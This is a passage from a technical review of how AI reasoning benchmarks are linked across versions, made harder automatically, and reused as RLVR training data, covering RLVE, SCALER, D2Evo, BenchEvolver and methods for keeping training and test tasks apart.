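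Using several anchor models reduces noise and can reveal whether the new version still measures the same thing. If one anchor gives a shift of 2.5 and another gives 1.0, the new version has probably changed what the test measures, and no single shift can convert scores between versions. For example, Qwen-3.7-Max and GPT-5.4 would have given very different shifts for BenchEvolver's rewritten problems. A model that was used to select the hard items is unsuitable as an anchor because its score on the new version is too low, which makes the version look harder than it is and every later model look stronger.

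Linking works best with a table of each model's result on each item, though the table can have gaps. The Stanford AIMS Lab's table for Humanity's Last Exam covers 19 models and 1,792 items, with 39% of the cells filled. A Rasch fit can place all the models and items on one scale as long as shared models and items connect every part of the table.

Epoch AI's capabilities index applies the idea to whole benchmarks. It estimates an ability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. Models that have been tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks to a common scale. The index can then place a new model on that scale using only its scores on hard benchmarks. However, it treats mathematics, programming and other skills as one ability, so it can hide a model's particular strengths.

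### A benchmark that hardens by rule

Li and colleagues built a benchmark that becomes harder automatically and corrects its scores with a single anchor. It has 76 Lean problems at three levels: simple lemmas, competition problems and problems from the Putnam, a difficult university contest. It tests agents that all use the same DeepSeek model. In each of 15 generations, agents rewrite the instructions and tools they use to search for proofs, and the benchmark scores the results.

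If the best agent solves more than 30% of the problems, the system removes up to six that every agent in that generation solved. It replaces each with a problem from the next level if the best agent has solved at least 70% of the current level, and otherwise with a new one from the same level. It then runs the best agent on the new set and updates a difficulty coefficient:

new coefficient = old coefficient × (score on the old set / score on the new set)

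An agent's corrected score is its raw score times a coefficient. If the agent scores 39% before a version change and 32% after, the coefficient rises by a factor of 39/32, or about 1.22. Over the run, the coefficient rose from 1 to 3.17.

The researchers also tested some agents on 244 competition problems that never changed and played no part in the selection. This makes it possible to see how well the correction worked:

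| Agent | Generation | Raw score | Coefficient | Corrected score | Fixed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 37% | 1.00 | 0.37 | 12.7% |
| c12 | 2 | 62% | 1.11 | 0.69 | 38.9% |
| c52 | 9 | 33% | 2.07 | 0.68 | 11.9% |
| c99 | 13 | 29% | 3.17 | 0.92 | 40.6% |
| c144 | 15 | 30% | 3.17 | 0.96 | 45.1% |

The last agent looks weaker than the first on raw scores, and the correction rightly reverses that. But after correction, c52 rates as equal to c12 and almost twice as good as the starting agent, even though it did slightly worse than the starting agent on the fixed test. The fixed test has a different mix of problems, so c52 may have specialised in the active benchmark's problems. Chance variation in a 76-problem score could explain only part of such a large difference.

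The formula is another likely cause. It assumes that a harder set lowers every agent's score by the same proportion. If the anchor falls from 50% to 25%, the coefficient doubles. Under the Rasch model, an agent that scored 90% on the old set would then score 75% on the new one, for a corrected score of 150%. An agent that scored 20% would fall to 7.7%, for a corrected score of only 15%. The correction overstates the scores of agents stronger than the anchor and understates those of weaker ones. Applying the shift on the ability scale would avoid this.

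The result is promising but limited evidence for hardening a benchmark during such a search. The best agent from the run with a changing benchmark solved 45.1% of the fixed test, compared with 32.0% for the best agent from the run with an unchanged one. Li and colleagues ran each version only once, and they tested nine agents from the changing-benchmark run but only two from the other, which gave the changing-benchmark run more chances to produce a high score.

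### How errors build up

Comparing scores across many versions requires a chain of links, and error accumulates with each link. If each shift has an independent standard error of 0.37, as in the example with one anchor model, the standard error is 0.74 after four links and about 1.1 after nine. An error of 1.1 alone could make a model with an even chance on an item appear to have a 75% chance. Using five anchor models instead of one would cut the standard error by a little more than half, if their errors were independent.

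A bias in the same direction at every link grows faster than random error, and adding anchors doesn't reduce it. If every link makes the new version look 0.1 units harder than it is, the tenth version will look 0.9 units too hard.

The Lean benchmark has a bias of this kind. Its anchor is the best agent of each generation, and luck usually raises the best of several scores a little. That luck tends to disappear on the new set, so the agent's score falls even if the problems are no harder. If luck had raised the anchor's old score by 5% before each of the coefficient's eleven increases, it would have multiplied the coefficient by 1.05^11, or 1.71, and difficulty would really have increased by a factor of 1.85 instead of 3.17. Running the winner again on the old set before computing the ratio would remove most of this bias and take 76 more attempts.

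Testers can also shorten the chain by running one model on versions that are far apart. This works only while the model's score is not near zero on the new version or near 100% on the old one.

The fixed test that exposed c52 is a further safeguard, because its scores need no correction. But it too will be useful only for a limited time. Goedel-Architect, a proof system designed by people and built on a different model, already solves 99.2% of its 244 problems. A tester checking the strongest provers this way would need a harder fixed test, and would also have to link it to the old one.

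## What happens when models train on the harder tasks

Harder test problems with reliable answer keys can also be used as training data. RLVR needs only a problem and a verifier, and most methods of renewing a reasoning test produce both. Training and testing also work best with problems of similar difficulty, which a model solves about half the time. The Lean benchmark that became harder over 15 generations tested agents built on one unchanging model. If developers instead train the model on the new tasks, those tasks become easier for it, so the next version of the test has to be even harder.

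### How RLVE raises the difficulty

For *RLVE* (2025), presented at ICML 2026, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues wrote 400 problem generators by hand, covering tasks from sorting and integration to Sudoku and adapted programming contest problems. Each generator has a verifier and a difficulty level that starts at 0 and has no upper limit. In sorting, the list has about 3 × 1.1^level numbers, so it grows from 3 at level 0 to about 20 at level 20.

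The model has to work without running code, while the verifier can run programs. Some generators also use problems that are easier to check than to solve. For integration, the generator picks a function, differentiates it and gives the model the derivative to integrate. The verifier checks the model's answer by differentiating it, so the software never has to solve an integral.

During training, each generator has its own range of levels, which changes as follows:

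1. The range starts with level 0 only.
2. For each new problem, the software picks a generator at random, then a level at random from that generator's range.
3. It counts the model's attempts and successes at the highest level in the range. It waits until it has at least as many attempts as eight problems provide.
4. If at least 90% of those attempts succeeded, it adds the next level. It then restarts the count, whether or not it added one.
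5. If the range now has more than four levels, it drops the lowest.

With 16 attempts per problem, the decision on whether to raise the difficulty comes after 128 attempts, and 116 successes are enough. A generator using levels 2 to 5 then moves to levels 3 to 6, and the range never moves back down.

This rule favors easy problems, because once a range has four levels, the model has already reached 90% on three of them. At that success rate, all 16 attempts in a group are correct 19% of the time, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from. The training software discards such groups and draws new problems. Partial credit also helps. The sorting verifier's reward is the share of correctly placed numbers raised to the tenth power, so two wrong answers can earn different rewards.

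To test the rule, Zeng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on sorting and multiplication, using either the moving range of difficulty levels or a fixed one. With levels fixed at 0 to 1, the model mastered all the problems, and the share of useful ones fell to zero. With levels fixed at 0 to 100, far fewer problems stayed useful than with the moving range, and the model learned less. Even a fixed range of 0 to 20, which matched the levels in the test, did no better than the moving range.

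They then trained four models on 256 generators at once. After 400 steps, the highest difficulty level in use varied from 0 to 12 across generators. A fixed range of 0 to 20 covered all of these, but models trained on it consistently did worse. A single range can't suit every generator, because level 5 may be easy in one and impossible in another.

The main experiment started from ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU hours of RLVR on about 136,000 problems. Training on all 400 generators raised its average over six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points in about 1,100 GPU hours, while continuing the original training raised it by only 0.49 points in 3,600 hours.

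That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adjusting the difficulty, because the generators also gave the model new kinds of problem, and variety clearly matters. When Zeng and colleagues trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 generators, each larger collection improved accuracy on 50 generators the models had never trained on.

### Automatic generators and a model that writes its own problems

Writing 400 generators took what Zeng and colleagues call substantial human effort, and their attempts to have models do it ran into ambiguous problems and unreliable verifiers. *SCALER* (Xu, Xiao et al., 2026) automated the work, starting from existing programming contest problems. A language model writes a program that produces random inputs of a chosen size. The model in training must work out the output itself, and the contest's reference solution supplies the correct answer. The researchers kept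 a generator only if several reference solutions gave the same outputs for its inputs and the answers varied enough between inputs. They obtained 2,739 generators from 4,973 suitable problems.

SCALER adjusts the difficulty after every step:

new level = old level + step size × (success rate − target rate)

The level can't go below 0 or above the generator's maximum. If the target is 0.5, the step size is 1 and the model gets 6 of 8 attempts right, the level rises by 0.25. If it gets 2 right, the level falls by the same amount. Unlike RLVE's rule, this one makes problems easier again when a model loses a skill.

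Training uses 64 generators at a time. SCALER replaces a generator if its level has shown no upward trend over the last ten steps, or if the model has either failed every attempt or stayed at the maximum level for five steps in a row. The replaced generator returns to the pool and may be used again.

The table shows average scores on five benchmarks after training on SCALER, RLVE's generators or one of two fixed collections of maths problems.

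| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 35.9% |
| DeepMath, 103,000 problems | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| MATH, 7,500 problems | 38.9% | 52.0% |
| RLVE | 37.8% | 53.5% |
| SCALER | 40.2% | 54.3% |

SCALER has the highest average for both models, but its lead over RLVE on the larger one is only 0.7 points. Three SCALER runs on the smaller model differed from each other by about that much. The comparison with the fixed collections is also uneven, because SCALER used about 960 GPU hours on the larger model and training on the fixed collections used 475 to 490. All the runs had the same number of training steps, but SCALER's harder problems led the model to write longer answers.

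Automatic conversion can also change what a problem tests. In one contest problem from the paper, the solver may reverse the signs of numbers at the start and end of a list to make the total as large as possible. The printed generator draws only positive numbers, so the solver only has to add them up. In another, the solver may raise any of the numbers by one to get as many different values as possible. The printed generator draws numbers that are already all different, so the answer is always the length of the list, which the problem states. SCALER's check for varied answers should have rejected the second generator, so the printed code may be a simplified version. If a tester used generators like these, raising the difficulty level would only make the list longer.

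*D2Evo* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses difficulty to choose real problems and then has the model write more like them. In each round, the current model attempts each of 7,000 maths problems 32 times. The method keeps those with a difficulty between 0.4 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model then learns to write similar problems, earning the full reward when its own success rate on a new problem falls within a target band. Finally, it trains to solve both the real and the new problems.

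Three rounds of D2Evo, which used fewer than 2,000 real problems, raised the average over seven maths benchmarks from 43.9% to 51.4% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 47.2% to 55.3% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Both models improved in every round. Ordinary training on 19,000 real problems brought them to 49.3% and 52.7%. With R-Zero, an earlier method that writes problems without real examples, the larger model lost 1.5 points between the first and third rounds.

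D2Evo's answer keys are much less reliable than a generator's. The model sets each key by majority vote among its own attempts. For the 4-billion-parameter model, these keys matched GPT-5.2's answers on 64.5% of first-round problems and 76.5% of third-round problems. Zhang and colleagues use GPT-5.2 to check the keys before training, so the method still depends on a stronger model.

### Training on BenchEvolver's rewritten problems

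*BenchEvolver* provides the most direct evidence that a method for renewing a benchmark also produces training data. In the study, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, rewrote problems and then trained on the results. The study started with 880 LiveCodeBench problems published before January 2025. The model rewrote only those it had solved in all five of its first attempts, and the system kept a rewrite only if the model solved it less often than the original but still sometimes succeeded. This produced 586 new problems from 404 of the originals.

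They then trained the model with GRPO on the 880 seeds, the 586 rewritten problems or all 1,466 together, with two runs for each. They tested the trained models on the 80 hard problems in LiveCodeBench v6, which were not used in training, and on the 96 easy problems in LiveCodeBench-Pro. A third test used 35 problems rewritten by a different model, Gemini-3-Flash.

| Training data | LiveCodeBench v6 Hard | LiveCodeBench-Pro Easy | Rewritten by Gemini |
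|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 64.6% | 30.5% |
| Seeds | 45.1% | 70.8% | 33.7% |
| Rewritten problems | 47.6% | 71.8% | 38.2% |
| Both | 48.7% | 72.9% | 37.3% |

The rewritten problems helped more than the seeds on all three tests, even though there were fewer rewritten problems. This must be partly because the model had already solved at least 404 of the 880 seeds on every attempt, so it had little left to learn from them. The experiment didn't include new human-written problems of similar difficulty, so it doesn't show whether rewriting is better than finding harder problems.

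The differences are also small in absolute terms. On LiveCodeBench v6 Hard, adding the rewritten problems to the seeds raised the score by 3.6 points, or about three problems out of 80. On LiveCodeBench-Pro, the gain was two problems out of 96. Two runs give only a rough idea of how much such results vary by chance.

The scores are also a little too high because, for each test and training set, the researchers reported the average of the two runs at the point in training where it was highest. Someone choosing which version of a model to release can't use the test scores to choose. Reporting the highest average inflates the gains over the untrained model more than the differences between training sets, because all the trained models had the same advantage.

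In the third test, training gpt-oss-20b on its own rewrites raised its score on Gemini's rewrites by 7.8 points, compared with 3.2 for training on the seeds. The model therefore learned something that carried over to problems written by another model. But both models used the same rewriting procedure, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with its style. One round of training removed about a ninth of the failures that the rewritten test had exposed.

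The researchers ran only one round and left repeated rounds to future work. A second round would test whether the improved model, rewriting problems again, could produce ones that were still correct and still hard for it to solve.

### Solved problems can still teach

Developers can also keep training on problems that a model has nearly mastered. Kim and colleagues did this with a method called failure-prefix conditioning, using the MATH problems that their small model almost always solved. For each problem, they took one of the model's rare wrong attempts and cut it off at nine points. They had the model continue from each point and kept the cut that brought its success rate closest to 50%. They then trained the model from that point, so it had to recover from the mistake.

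This raised the model's average benchmark score from 40.6% to 44.5%, slightly above the 44.0% from fresh half-solved problems. Simply cutting every wrong attempt in half worked almost as well, at 44.3%. Further training on the same cuts did not improve the score further, but a second round with fresh mistakes raised it to 45.0%.

After this training, the model's accuracy fell by 6.5 points when it had to continue from the first 30% of a wrong attempt, compared with 12.0 points before. But it also gained less when given the start of a correct attempt, 12.1 points instead of 20.0, so it had become somewhat too willing to abandon sound reasoning.

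Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, found a way to use problems that a model solved in all eight attempts. They asked the model to write deliberately wrong solutions and put two of these in each group with six correct ones. GRPO then gives the correct solutions an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73, instead of zero for all eight. Averaged over eight benchmarks, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 31.5%, compared with 28.9% after ordinary training, and a 4-billion-parameter model scored 41.2%, compared with 38.7%. These are gains of 2.6 and 2.5 percentage points, or 9.0% and 6.4% of the scores after ordinary training, which are the figures the paper reports.

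The wrong solutions had to contain wrong reasoning. When Yang and colleagues took correct solutions and changed only the final answers, both models did worse than after ordinary training, even though the rewards varied just as much. In a longer run, they also searched for newly solved problems as the model improved. By step 80, they had added 443 to the collection, and the model's score on AIME 2025 had risen from 22% to 33%.

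These experiments used small models, and Kim and colleagues tested only mathematics. If the methods also work for leading models, a shortage of hard problems will slow training less than it slows testing. A developer can get some training signal from a problem the model has mastered by changing where the attempt starts or what the software compares the attempt with, but these changes don't help a tester who wants to know how well the model solves the original problem.

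### A loop that changes what it measures

*Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes an automated loop for improving a model's score on one target benchmark. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 studies the model's failures, adds training examples, trains the model and tests it again. The loop treats progress as stalled when the smoothed gain stays below 0.1 points per 10,000 added examples for three rounds. It then keeps the target but collects different evidence about what to fix. It first breaks down the existing results in more detail. If that doesn't help, it adds a harder part of the benchmark, choosing the hardest one on which a reference model scores between 20% and 60%. As a last resort, it adds a related benchmark.

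The first step can show that a stalled score has a mundane cause. On two reading tests, 31% of the model's answers were too long. The agent found that some of the added training examples, unlike the original ones, contained no reasoning. After it rewrote them in the format of the originals, only 8% of answers were too long, and one score rose from 87.2% to 90.3% and the other from 66% to 69%. A tester looking only at the earlier scores might have concluded that the model had reached its limit.

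Across eight benchmarks, the average was 73.7%, compared with 66.4% for a loop that used only the target's overall score. Each result comes from the best version in a separate run aimed at that benchmark, so no single model achieved that average. The loop trained models to imitate worked examples instead of using RLVR, and the benchmarks covered long documents and instruction following. These results are therefore weak evidence about how RLVR affects reasoning tests.

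It does show how quickly benchmarks can stop being independent tests of a model. To improve the score on LongBench v2, a test of reading long documents, the agent used two other reading benchmarks to decide what training data to add. Even if no test question entered the training data, the scores on all three benchmarks partly reflected how well the agent had tuned the model to them.

### Keeping training and test tasks apart

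If a model has trained on a problem generator, its score on new instances from that generator mainly measures skill at that type of problem, even though it can't have memorised those instances. For example, a model trained on RLVE's sorting problems may sort a new list perfectly without having improved at planning a route.

Zeng and colleagues handled this by keeping 50 generators out of training and testing on 50 problems from each. This is a much better test of general reasoning, but they chose the 50 at random, so some may closely resemble generators used in training. If one generator produces problems about counting the paths through a graph and another produces problems about counting the cycles, training on one may prepare a model for the other. Testers should therefore group generators by the method needed to solve their problems, then hold out whole groups.

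That is only possible if the tester knows what a model trained on. The large companies don't disclose this in enough detail, and anyone can download the generators in RLVE or Reasoning Gym, so it is safest to assume that leading models have trained on any public generator. A private generator stays useful for longer, but companies can write similar ones once they know the format, as may have happened with the games in ARC-AGI-3.

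Using problems published after a model's training ended offers some protection, but the date that matters is the original problem's, since rewriting an old contest problem today doesn't make its main idea new. Having a different author write the test also helps, provided that the author starts from different material. SCALER and MetaBench-Harness were developed separately, but both drew on CodeContests. SCALER used it to build training generators, and MetaBench-Harness rewrote its problems into harder test problems. A model trained on SCALER could therefore be tested on rewritten versions of problems it had practised on. Testers should record the source of every seed problem and avoid collections that are common in training.

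A tester can estimate how much specific practice has helped by comparing scores on two sets of problems, one from a public generator and one from a private family. Suppose older models, released before either generator existed, score 50% on both sets. If a new model scores 90% on the public set and 60% on the private one, the difference is 1.8 units on the Rasch scale, and the public set would greatly overstate the model's progress on unfamiliar problems. The tester should use several private families, because any single one may suit or disadvantage a particular model.

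### The experiment that is still needed

None of these studies tracked whether the harder tasks kept separating models over several rounds of training. D2Evo ran three rounds, but measured how much each model improved on ordinary benchmarks. RLVE recorded the levels that models reached, and BenchEvolver trained one model for one round. A method could keep improving models on ordinary benchmarks while its newest problems became less and less useful for ranking them.

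To find out, researchers could start with six open models of similar ability from different developers. In each round, the models would write a new batch of tasks. The researchers would split the batch by problem family, keeping 400 items for testing and using the other families for training. They would train a copy of each model and keep the original unchanged. They would then test all the old and new versions on the 400 items and on recent problems written by people. The trained copies would write the next batch.

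The main result would be how many of the 15 pairs of newly trained models each test separated. With 400 items and scores near 50%, a lead of about 7 points is enough to separate two models. Every round needs the same number of items so that the counts are comparable. The original models would serve as anchors until their scores came too close to zero, and then trained copies from earlier rounds could replace them. Experts would also have to check the answer keys in a sample of each batch.

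Separation could fall because the problems have become too easy, in which case scores would approach 100%, or because training on the same tasks has made the models more alike, in which case they could be tied at 50%. To distinguish these causes, the researchers could run a second version in which each model trains only on its own tasks. Both versions would need at least three training runs per model. The researchers would also need to record the cost of each valid item, since a method that needs ten times as many attempts every round would soon become too expensive to use.
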